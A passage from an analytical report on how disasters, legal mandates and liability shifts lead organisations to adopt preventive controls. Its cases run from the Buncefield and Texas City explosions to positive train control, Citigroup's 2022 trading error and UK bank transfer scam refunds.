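Weak enforcement is part of the explanation. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported that the CSB criticised OSHA for failing to enforce the rule at plants such as Texas City. OSHA had concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, because a refinery with few everyday injuries can still be close to a disaster.

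The refinery had also had warnings. Its blowdown systems were involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and BP investigated only three of them. Operators had overfilled another tower in similar circumstances in 1994.

By April 2025 the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, but not every refinery had learned from the accident. In 2022 a fire broke out at a BP refinery in Ohio after operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours. According to the CSB's report on the fire, summarised in AIHA (2024), people can handle at most 10 alarms in 10 minutes. The operators received an average of about 51 for every 10 minutes, and at one point 281. In such a control room, it is optimistic to assume that an alarm will fail only 1 time in 10.

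### Buncefield, December 2005

The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, had an automatic trip. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the tank was built in the early 1980s with an independent high-level switch. A lack of technology therefore cannot explain the overflow more than twenty years later.

The official account of the accident is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the UK regulators responsible for major accident hazards. Tank 912 began to receive petrol on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, so the control room screen showed a constant level while the tank continued to fill. The tank had three level alarms, but all of them relied on that gauge, so they gave no more protection against this fault than a single alarm would have, and none sounded.

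The independent switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it also failed. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the top of the tank. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. It exploded shortly after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

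The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever imitated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold it in the middle, but the contractor who installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the disabled position or fall into it after a test. The formula λT/2 assumes that every test leaves the trip working, but at Buncefield a test could leave it disabled, which is the case in the last row of the table.

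There were many warnings here too. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. In April 2004 staff knew the tank's previous switch was broken, but they kept using the tank until a replacement arrived in July. Another busy petrol tank had gone at least nine months without a switch. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

Supervisors also used the alarms to control routine filling and sometimes let the level rise past them. They had little control over two of the three pipelines, and staff understood that slowing or stopping those two could bring the site a financial penalty. The penalty for an unnecessary stop was immediate and familiar to them, but most operators would never see a spill.

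### What changed after Buncefield

In March 2007, 15 months after the explosion, the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board made 25 recommendations for fuel depots in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*. The report gave most weight to keeping fuel in the tank and called for high-integrity systems to do so.

The regulators planned to act on this using their existing powers under the major accident regulations, according to the UK government's progress report *The Buncefield Investigation*. Those regulations already required companies to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. This duty was broad enough to cover equipment the regulations did not name, so the regulators did not need a new law.

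The COMAH Competent Authority restated two principles from an earlier inquiry into Texas City. Protection should not rely on operators responding to alarms, and protection against overfilling should be independent of the equipment used for everyday monitoring. Together, these principles amount to requiring an automatic trip with its own sensor. Regulators, companies and unions agreed new standards for every UK site storing large volumes of petrol, and the regulators monitored the upgrades. These standards came closer than any of the earlier rules to making a trip compulsory for a whole class of equipment.

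The switch's manufacturer made a simpler change by adding a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The switch therefore no longer depends on somebody understanding what the padlock is for.

Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Buncefield response* page. Total, the oil company that ran the site, was fined £2.6 million, and the contractor that had installed the switch without its padlock was fined £1,000.

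Buncefield is fairly strong evidence that an accident can make automatic shutdowns standard. The equipment had been available for decades, and the main thing that changed before the new standards was the explosion. Regulators already had the legal powers they needed, and they acknowledged that they had learned nothing new from the disaster about preventing accidents. The explosion gave them and the companies a reason to act on what they already knew.

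### How often disasters lead to rules

Political scientists call such disasters focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described them as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. They attract attention but do not always lead to a new policy. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in the US and found that their effect on policy depends partly on whether an organised group is ready to use the event to argue for change. Scientists and engineers pressed for better protection after earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes.

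This fits the chemical cases fairly well. OSHA's proposal came nine months after Pasadena, which is quick for a federal rule and suggests that much of the work had begun earlier. When the Buncefield accident happened, regulators already had a legal duty to enforce and an engineering standard to apply. Bhopal killed far more people than either accident, but it happened in another country, and the US rule took much longer to follow.

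Birkland's definition also helps explain why near misses change so little. Only people at each plant knew about the 14 stuck gauges at Buncefield or the earlier incidents at Texas City. Both were useful evidence of the risk, but neither put public pressure on anyone to act.

Very few accidents lead to a rule, even among those that companies must report. In 2014, EPA counted 147 reportable accidents at the facilities it regulates, and in 2023 it counted 81. If the decline was steady, there were more than 1,000 over the ten years. EPA made three major revisions to its rule between 2017 and 2024, and only the first had a clear link to an accident. That 2017 revision followed an executive order that President Obama signed in August 2013, four months after a fertiliser explosion in West, Texas. The 2019 revision removed most of the prevention requirements added in 2017, and the 2024 revision followed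 from an order on climate change and environmental justice.

This comparison understates how often disasters matter, because most reportable accidents are far smaller than Buncefield or Texas City. But it is consistent with Nohrstedt and colleagues' study of natural disasters, which found no association between disasters and improved policy. Accidents can also lead to preventive controls indirectly, through other triggers. For example, boiler explosions created business for insurers, and train collisions led to laws on automatic braking.

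### The US rule in 2026

The 2024 revision went further than OSHA's rule by requiring some plants to install a safeguard as well as analyse the risk. It applied to refineries and chemical plants that were within a mile of another such plant, used hydrogen fluoride in a particular refining process, or had had a recent reportable accident. These plants had to adopt at least one practicable passive measure, such as a blast wall, or an equally protective combination of active and procedural measures. Alarms and automatic trips both count as active measures, so companies could still choose between them.

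In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw the requirement. It estimated that this change would save companies about $169 million a year, out of roughly $235–240 million for the whole proposal. Only newly built processes would still need an analysis of safer alternatives, and their owners would not have to act on it. *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs* (Reilly, 2026) describes the proposal as the latest turn in a regulatory dispute that has lasted almost a decade.

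The comment period ended on 11 May, after EPA extended it (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Extends Comment Period for Proposed Risk Management Program Updates*, 2026). In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), but none had appeared by early December. Unless EPA completes the change, companies must comply with the 2024 requirement from 10 May 2027.

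EPA argues that accidents were already declining and that it has no specific data showing that the requirement would reduce them further. Adjusted for the falling number of facilities, the annual accident rate dropped from about 1 in 84 to 1 in 142. This suggests that many plants already had effective safety programmes, but it provides little evidence about the new requirement, which has not yet taken effect. The trend also depends on which accidents are counted. Releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years, according to *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

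Better data may be hard to get because serious accidents are rare. New Jersey has had similar rules for years, but the relevant industries had at most two accidents a year, so EPA could not tell whether the rules worked. In the worked example, too, a hundred tanks with alarms but no trips have about a 37% chance of going a year without a spill, so a regulator comparing them with a hundred tanks that had trips could easily see no difference.

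## Legal mandates as a trigger: payment authentication, train braking and trading limits

The chemical plant rules required companies to analyse their hazards but mostly let them choose the equipment. In other industries, legislators have required a specific preventive control. European law makes payment companies verify a payer's identity in a set way, and US law makes railroads install equipment that brakes a train automatically. UK trading rules are looser, since they require investment firms to prevent erroneous orders but let each firm design its own limits.

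### Strong customer authentication in Europe

A thief who has copied the details of a payment card can spend money in any online shop that asks for nothing else. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, passed in 2015, addressed this by requiring strong customer authentication (SCA), which is multi-factor authentication for payments. The payer might need a password and a code from their phone. For online payments, the code is valid only for the amount and payee the payer specified, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

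Strong customer authentication (SCA) is a hard block for a thief who lacks the second proof, but it is closer to a soft stop for the account holder. If a fraudster persuades a customer to send money, the customer can supply both proofs and the payment goes through.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued the technical standards in 2018, and EBA (2025) dates the requirement itself to 2020, five years after the directive. The standards contain a long list of exemptions. Banks and other payment companies can skip SCA for:

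- contactless and other low-value payments
- unattended machines such as toll gates
- recurring payments, and payees on the customer's list of trusted recipients
- transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank
- corporate payment systems with equivalent security
- remote payments of up to €500 that look low-risk, if the company has a low fraud rate.

A company that uses an exemption is liable for any unauthorised payment that results. The mandate therefore has a small liability shift inside it.

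The exemptions from strong customer authentication (SCA) cover many payments. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, payers used SCA for 77% of electronic credit transfers by value in 2024. For card payments, the share was 64% by value but only 40% by number, largely because people now pay by contactless card in shops.

Some of the gaps are harder to defend. Companies reported 26% of remote card payments without SCA as outside the rule altogether, and the EBA and ECB want further investigation into whether companies are applying the rule correctly. The exemption for low-risk payments has a mixed record. Remote card payments exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08–0.09% in 2024, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments, although that average includes payments made with SCA.

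### Fraud rates with and without SCA

The headline figures support the mandate. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus three neighbouring countries, had twice the fraud rate without SCA as with it. For card payments to recipients outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

Companies choose which payments to exempt from SCA, and they try to exempt the safe ones, so these figures do not come from a randomized comparison. This selection explains why the fraud rate for credit transfers was higher with SCA than without it. The exempt transfers include payments between a customer's own accounts, which offer a fraudster little, while companies usually apply SCA to larger and riskier transfers.

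The card figures could mislead in either direction. In 2024 the fraud rate by value was 0.091% for remote card payments and 0.007% for payments in person. Suppose that SCA had no effect at all, but that remote payments made up 20% of authenticated payments by value and 50% of unauthenticated ones. The two fraud rates would then be

0.2 × 0.091% + 0.8 × 0.007% = 0.024% with SCA

0.5 × 0.091% + 0.5 × 0.007% = 0.049% without SCA

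and unauthenticated payments would still look twice as risky. The 20% and 50% are invented, and the real mix may well run the other way, because most unauthenticated card payments are contactless payments in shops. In that case the published comparison understates what SCA does.

Fraudsters also choose their targets. If they look for payments that need no second proof, SCA raises the fraud rate on those payments by pushing fraud there from elsewhere. Extending SCA to those payments would then prevent less fraud than the gap in fraud rates suggests, because some fraudsters would switch targets again.

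Card fraud was about 17 times as high for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require SCA, as for domestic payments. But authenticated payments to recipients outside the EEA also had much higher fraud rates than payments within it, so something besides SCA must account for part of the difference. Complete data for the EEA begin only in 2022, when SCA was already in force, so they can't be used to compare fraud before and after the mandate.

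Strong customer authentication probably reduces card fraud, because a stolen card number is less useful to a thief who also needs the victim's phone. The size of the reduction is unknown.

Requiring a second proof of identity has done less to stop fraudsters who deceive the payer. Such deception accounted for 65% of the value of credit transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The total value of fraudulent credit transfers rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, and customers bore about 85% of the losses. Reimbursement rules for scams address this problem more directly than a second proof of identity can.

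### Train braking before the mandate

US railroads could stop trains automatically long before Congress required it. The Federal Railroad Administration's final rule, *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), traces such systems back to the early 1920s. A federal commission ordered railroads to install them on a significant part of the network. After the Second World War, as passenger traffic declined and railroads ran short of money, the commission let them remove many of the systems. Mandates can therefore lapse when the industry can no longer easily pay for them.

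In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to study whether it could require automatic train control. In 1987, after another collision injured 153 people, the NTSB recommended that the FRA require the technology, and in 1990 it put the technology on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. By the fiftieth anniversary of the Darien collision, the NTSB had investigated more than 150 accidents that the technology could have prevented, which killed almost 300 people (NTSB, 2019).

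The modern version, positive train control, slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch in the wrong position. In the 1980s railroads tested two early digital systems with reasonable success but did not install them widely, mainly because of the cost. The FRA told Congress in 1994 that the safety benefits could not justify an immediate mandate, and it reached the same conclusion ten years later.

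The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tried encouragement instead, spending about $40 million on prototypes and issuing a rule in 2005 meant to make voluntary installation easier. BNSF, a major freight railroad, won approval in 2006 to install a system on 35 sections of its network. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had already equipped its line between New Haven and Boston, where it wanted to run trains at up to 150 miles an hour. The FRA had ordered every operator on that line to take part. Elsewhere, railroads planned "very slow deployments", according to the FRA.

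### Chatsworth and the law of October 2008

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the commuter train's engineer had been texting, and that positive train control would have stopped the train short of the signal. The signal itself could not stop the train, so it worked only if the engineer looked at it.

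President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. Congress had begun work well before it happened, so the crash alone does not explain the mandate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2007 | A bill that would require positive train control enters the House |
| October 2007 | The House passes it |
| 1 August 2008 | The Senate passes an amended version |
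| 12 September 2008 | The Chatsworth collision |
| 24 September 2008 | The House accepts the Senate's version with a further amendment |
| 1 October 2008 | The Senate agrees |
| 16 October 2008 | The President signs the law |

The legislative process was already 16 months old when the Chatsworth crash happened, so the crash can't have started it. It may have decided the outcome, since a bill that has passed both chambers in different versions can still fail. Five senators mentioned the crash in the final debate. One of the law's Senate backers later recalled meeting some of the families and then working with Senator Feinstein to pass it (Congressional Record, 2015). The Federal Railroad Administration attributes the law partly to Chatsworth and partly to other accidents, including a 2005 derailment in Graniteville, South Carolina, where a chlorine leak killed nine people.

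Thirty-four days is too short to show whether the crash alone would have led railroads to install the equipment, but the 39 years from Darien to Chatsworth provide a much longer test. During those years railroads had preventable collisions but no national mandate, and most of the network remained without automatic braking. After the law, every railroad it covered installed the equipment. The accidents therefore seem to have had most of their effect through the mandate. Metrolink, which had the Chatsworth crash, is a partial exception. In 2015 it was one of only three railroads on course to meet the original deadline, so the crash may have pushed it to move faster than the law alone would have.

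### The cost of the train mandate and its missed deadlines

The FRA had to write a rule that it did not think was worth the money. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) sets out the agency's estimates for the first 20 years:

| Discount rate | Costs | Benefits | Costs per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $13.2 billion | $674 million | about $20 |
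| 7% | $9.5 billion | $440 million | about $22 |

As a rough check, KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, an Associated Press story from December 2017, counts 298 deaths in preventable crashes since 1969, or about six a year. If positive train control prevented all such deaths, it would save about 124 lives in 20 years, at more than $100 million each. This ignores the 6,763 people injured in the same crashes. Past averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. The Graniteville leak forced about 5,400 people out of their homes for almost two weeks, and a similar leak in a large city could be far worse. Congress accounted for this risk by covering busy freight lines that carry toxic gases as well as passenger lines.

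With costs estimated at 20 times the benefits, railroads had a defensible financial reason not to install the equipment before 2008. The estimate also suggests that the trigger was the law rather than a fall in the equipment's price.

Congress set a deadline of 31 December 2015 for positive train control. By 2013 GAO was reporting that railroads were having difficulty meeting it. In September 2015 House transportation committee leaders from both parties said that nearly every railroad would miss the deadline and that an extension was now necessary to prevent disruption to rail service (House Transportation Committee Democrats, 2015). Railroads had spent millions of dollars lobbying for an extension, according to WHYY's *Congress extends Positive Train Control deadline and the Highway Trust Fund's insolvency* (2015), and Congress granted one that October.

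Fatal crashes continued where installation was incomplete. In May 2015, a northbound Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. Amtrak had equipped only the southbound line there. In December 2017, almost two years after the original deadline, three people died when an Amtrak train crashed south of Seattle on a new route that had opened without the system.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December that positive train control was running on all 57,536 route miles that required it, two days before the final deadline. The work had involved 41 railroads and about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans, roughly a quarter of the higher cost estimate. Taxpayers therefore helped finance a preventive control that the railroads had judged too expensive to buy themselves.

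### Citigroup's 711 warnings

UK rules require firms that trade by computer to have effective controls that prevent erroneous orders, but do not specify where a firm must use a hard block and where a warning is enough. The London trading arm of the US bank Citigroup had both in 2022, when a typing mistake tested them.

The main account is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

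The trader checked the value on the screen, but a data feed was down and the system had replaced the missing price with −1. The screen showed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The trader could override all the soft warnings with one click, without reading them, and did so. The most useful warning should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value. A second pop-up showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

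| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them before they reached the trading system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest at 09:10. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes of the selling. The bank lost $48 million.

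Automatic controls stopped nearly all of the $444 billion, but the hard blocks were poorly set. They applied to each company's shares separately and stopped an order only if it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The $2 billion limit was 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million, far too large for this trade but well below the limit.

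A hard limit on the total value of the basket would have blocked all of it. Citigroup had had such a limit on its equivalent New York desk since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but had not extended it to London. The decision rule for blocking strongly supports a limit at that level. A hard block at $100 million, the level of London's soft warning, could stop many genuine baskets. A basket of more than $4 billion is much more likely to be a mistake, and briefly delaying a genuine one would do little harm compared with the loss a mistaken one could cause.

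Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, presumably to avoid needless stops. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the error. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

The detective controls did worse than the blocks. The system raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave. The team covering for it did not act on the alerts while its members were phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

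Citigroup added the missing hard limit in London on 13 May, 11 days after the error, and cut the limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. The speed of the change suggests that neither technology nor cost had been much of an obstacle. The error prompted the change after the rule alone had failed to, even though the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

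### Why the wording of a mandate matters

The payment and train cases are good evidence that a mandate can get organisations to adopt preventive controls they would otherwise delay. Both allow a rough comparison with companies not subject to the mandate. The EBA notes that payment companies outside the EEA, where SCA is not compulsory, often do not use it. Before the 2008 mandate, American railroads had the same kinds of accidents as later and much of the same technology available, but they installed little of it.

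A deadline is less effective when almost everyone is going to miss it. A regulator can punish one slow railroad, but enforcing the 2015 deadline against nearly all of them would have interrupted train services across the country. Each railroad also had less to fear from being late if most of the others were late too. The extension may have been unavoidable by September 2015, partly because so many railroads had fallen behind.

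Detailed rules are easier to enforce than rules that require a result. The FRA could count the miles of track with working equipment, and it certified each railroad's system. The trading rule requires firms to prevent erroneous orders, and a supervisor cannot tell from a list of controls whether a firm has done so. Citigroup had hard limits, hundreds of warnings and two monitoring teams. The regulators eventually decided that these controls did not satisfy the rule, but by then the firm had been trading with them for years.

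Detailed rules also have drawbacks, though. The train law required much the same equipment on quiet and busy passenger lines, with few exceptions, which partly explains the cost. The European standards avoided some of that expense through exemptions, but each exemption gave fraudsters another possible target. A rule that specifies only the result avoids both problems if somebody tests whether the controls work. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them. Sending an implausibly large basket through a test version of the whole chain could have revealed the missing limit before a trader did.

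## Moving the loss as a trigger: card fraud and bank transfer scams

A regulator who cannot tell whether a firm's controls work can make the firm pay when they fail. This liability shift does not guarantee good controls, since Citigroup bore its own trading losses and still lacked a hard limit in London. But a firm has even less reason to prevent losses that it can leave with customers.

### Disputed cash withdrawals in the US and Britain

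In the early 1990s, bank customers sometimes found cash withdrawals on their statements that they said they had never made. The bank's records showed the right card and PIN, and neither side could easily prove who had used them.

Ross Anderson's 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* described how differently the United States and Britain handled disputed withdrawals. After an American court preferred a customer's word to that of the bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund the money unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them.

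Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was advising customers who were suing British banks, so he was not neutral. But his argument doesn't depend on the details of the lawsuit. If a bank employee stole a card and its PIN, a British bank that refused to refund the customer lost nothing, so it had little reason to investigate or to pay for safer procedures. Dishonest staff knew that the bank was unlikely to catch them. The bank also kept no central record of complaints, so its managers could not see how the thefts happened. An American bank had to pay for the same theft, so it could save money by preventing the next one. Economists call the British problem moral hazard: people take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

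British estimates of cash machine errors increased once the banks had to defend them in court. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million transactions each day. During the lawsuit the estimate rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, more than forty times the minister's figure. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000.

American banks spent less on security than British banks, though this argument might seem to predict the opposite. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* that this puzzled him for years. The economist Hal Varian suggested that the law had shielded British banks, which made them careless and led to an epidemic of fraud. If so, a large security budget can be a sign of poor protection, and spending is a bad measure of whether a liability shift has worked.

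The American rule did not lead straight to prevention either. Anderson credited it with promoting encryption, which makes PINs harder to steal, but also video, a detective control that records who took the money. Video was valuable to banks because they could avoid a refund by proving that the customer was lying. Many banks also did without security modules, which hide PINs from a bank's own programmers. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but only 300 of these processing centres had bought the modules by late 1990.

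### Chip cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which lets the bank reject a duplicate. To get this protection, banks have to issue chip cards and shops have to buy terminals that read them, so neither gains much until the other has paid too.

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks dealt with this by moving the loss. If a thief used a counterfeit card, the side that had not adopted the chip would generally bear the cost. A shop that kept its old terminal would then pay for fraud that the card's issuer used to absorb, and it could avoid this by buying a new one. According to ADTmag's *Phantom Withdrawals* (2005), chip and PIN cards were widely used in the UK by October 2005 and had greatly reduced the risk of phantom withdrawals.

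In the US, the card networks announced their chip liability rule before thieves stole card data from Target in 2013, so the theft cannot have prompted the rule. But the rule took effect only after the theft, which may have led banks and shops to adopt chips sooner. Chips would have made the stolen data much less useful for counterfeiting cards, though they would not have kept the thieves out of Target's tills.

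Chips do little to stop a thief who types a stolen card number into a website. In 2025, fraud without the physical card accounted for £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost to fraud on UK cards, or 71%, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). Some of this fraud probably moved online because shops became harder to cheat. But people also buy far more online than they did in 2005, so the figure would have risen even if no criminal had changed methods.

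### The UK makes banks refund transfer scams

Neither a chip nor strong customer authentication stops customers from sending money to a criminal who has deceived them. The victim might pay for a car that does not exist or invest in a fake fund. The UK calls these authorised push payment scams because the victim authorises the transfer. For years, that was one reason banks left the loss with the victim.

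In September 2016 the consumer group Which? made a super-complaint (a formal complaint on behalf of consumers) about bank transfer scams. The industry adopted a voluntary code in May 2019. Banks that signed it promised to refund victims unless an exception applied, for instance if the victim had not taken enough notice of a warning.

The fullest account of what followed is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions. In 2023, firms in the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to scams, while firms outside it refunded 17%. The 17% excludes TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee. The firm that received the money generally paid nothing, even though it had provided the account the criminal used.

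Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024. The main terms are:

- The sending firm must normally refund the victim within five business days, and the receiving firm pays half.
- The duty stops at £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100.
- A firm can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.
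- The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It leaves out international payments, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

The cap matters less than it might seem, because more than 99% of eligible claims fall below it.

These rules determine who pays for a scam but don't require any particular method of preventing one. The PSR does mandate payee name checks. It first imposed them on the largest banking groups, then extended them in 2023 and 2024 until they covered about 99% of Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers. FF News reported that in February 2026 the PSR fined Bank of Ireland UK more than £3.7 million for missing its deadline. Name checks don't stop scams in which the victim knows the name on the account but has been deceived about its owner.

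On 30 October 2024, 23 days after refunds became compulsory, UK banks gained the power to delay suspicious payments for an extra 72 hours. Previously they could hold a payment only until the end of the next working day, according to the FCA's *Anti-fraud controls and complaint handling in firms*. The law permits the longer delay but does not require it. Because the refund rule gave banks a motive to stop scams at almost the same time, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

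### Why a bank that pays will hold a payment

The decision rule for blocking counts the whole loss from a harmful act, but a bank deciding for itself counts only its own share. If that share is s, blocking is worthwhile for the bank when

s(1−r)L > (1−p)/p × C

where, as before, L is the loss, r the recoverable share, p the chance that a flagged payment is a scam and C the cost of a wrong stop. A liability shift raises s and leaves everything else alone.

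UK Finance, the banks' trade association, calculated that 1 in 10,188 Faster Payments resulted in a scam in 2021, almost exactly the base rate in the earlier example. Software that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest payments would therefore again stop about ten honest payments for each scam.

Suppose each wrong stop costs the bank £50 in staff time and lost goodwill. Holding flagged payments then costs £500 for every scam it prevents. Suppose also that each scam would have taken £2,000 and that nobody would have recovered any of it. The table assumes that the average refund rates from 2023 apply to every scam.

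| Firm | Share of the loss it bears | Its cost if the scam succeeds | Is it worth spending £500 to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm outside the code, 2023 | 17% | £340 | No |
| Sending firm in the code, 2023 | 68% | £1,360 | Yes |
| Receiving firm, 2023 | 0% | £0 | No |
| Either firm, for an eligible claim since October 2024 | 50% | £1,000 | Yes |

The scam and the software are the same in every row. Only the payer changes, and that is enough to change the decision.

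With an equal split, neither firm may be willing to prevent a scam alone, even when prevention costs less than the loss. If each wrong stop cost £150, preventing the scam would cost £1,500, which is less than the £2,000 loss but more than either firm's £1,000 share. Making one firm pay the whole loss would give it enough reason to act, but the other firm would then have no reason to help. That help matters because scams need both a victim's account and a criminal's account, and each firm can see only one of them well.

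The rule also helps explain why firms would rather stop a payment than try to recover it later. Sending firms have recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims since the scheme began.

### What the firms bought

Frontier Economics asked 23 payment firms what they had done since April 2023. Their responses varied, as one would expect when a rule leaves the method open. The most common steps were better monitoring of customers' payments and more use of outside suppliers, which 12 of the firms mentioned. Some firms trained specialist teams to phone customers in the middle of a scam and "break the spell". One firm that had resisted blunt restrictions on particular kinds of payment later limited the value of crypto and international transfers.

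Receiving firms looked for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. They checked new customers more strictly, monitored incoming payments and froze suspicious accounts. These firms had borne almost none of the loss before the liability shift, so their measures are better evidence that the shift triggered prevention than improvements at sending firms that already paid refunds.

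The interviews also suggest that the money at stake influenced firms' decisions. One firm outside the old code said its new exposure had led the chief executive to review its fraud controls, and it called compulsory refunds "the main driver behind the investment". It bought machine-learning models and software that could hold risky payments and release them later. Firms that had signed the code more often said the rule had sped up existing plans. One said it had influenced "priorities and spend" but had not changed the firm's direction.

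Firms talking to a consultancy that works for their regulator have some reason to describe the regulator's policy as effective. But they were willing to dismiss another PSR policy, the publication since October 2023 of data comparing how much fraud the largest banking groups suffered and how much they refunded. Most firms discussed the data only when the interviewers raised it, and used it mainly to compare themselves with competitors. Frontier Economics also found no clear evidence that banks with poor results lost more customers. Publishing the comparisons seems to have been a much weaker trigger than making firms bear the losses.

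### Whether scams fell

The value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024 than in April–December 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. Because payments grew, losses fell by more as a proportion of the money people sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. The next best evidence is that scams fell most at the firms for which the rule changed the most. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their total payments, cut those rates by 52–94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some firms' rates did not fall.

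Part of this could be regression to the mean, since a firm with an exceptionally bad year will often have a better one next, whatever the rules. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the worst firms had received 25–40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best. Name checks are not a convincing rival explanation either, because the banks handling about 90% of transactions had introduced them from 2020.

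UK Finance's figures seem to contradict the fall. Losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms*. In the first half of 2026 they reached £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Much of the disagreement is about how scams are dated. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams can take an average of 18 months to report them, so many claims that banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the scheme began. To make its comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this misses frauds that unfold slowly, such as romance and investment scams, which UK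 Finance's report shows rising significantly. The objection is fair, and nobody can yet say whether the scheme has reduced these frauds.

Delays in reporting explain less of the increase in 2026. The number of cases rose by 25%, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods or services that never arrive. Buyers usually notice fairly soon when a purchase doesn't arrive. Frontier Economics had already found that the number of scam payments was rising again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly among low-value scams.

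One possible reason, based on the decision rule, is that a small scam can cost a bank less than preventing it. The average purchase scam in early 2026 took about £690, so each firm's half was about £345, compared with the £500 it costs to prevent a scam in the worked example. A bank following its own interest would stop the £2,000 scams and let many of the small ones through, and criminals who noticed could ask for less money at a time. The fall in the first year is credible, but it may not have lasted, especially for small purchases.

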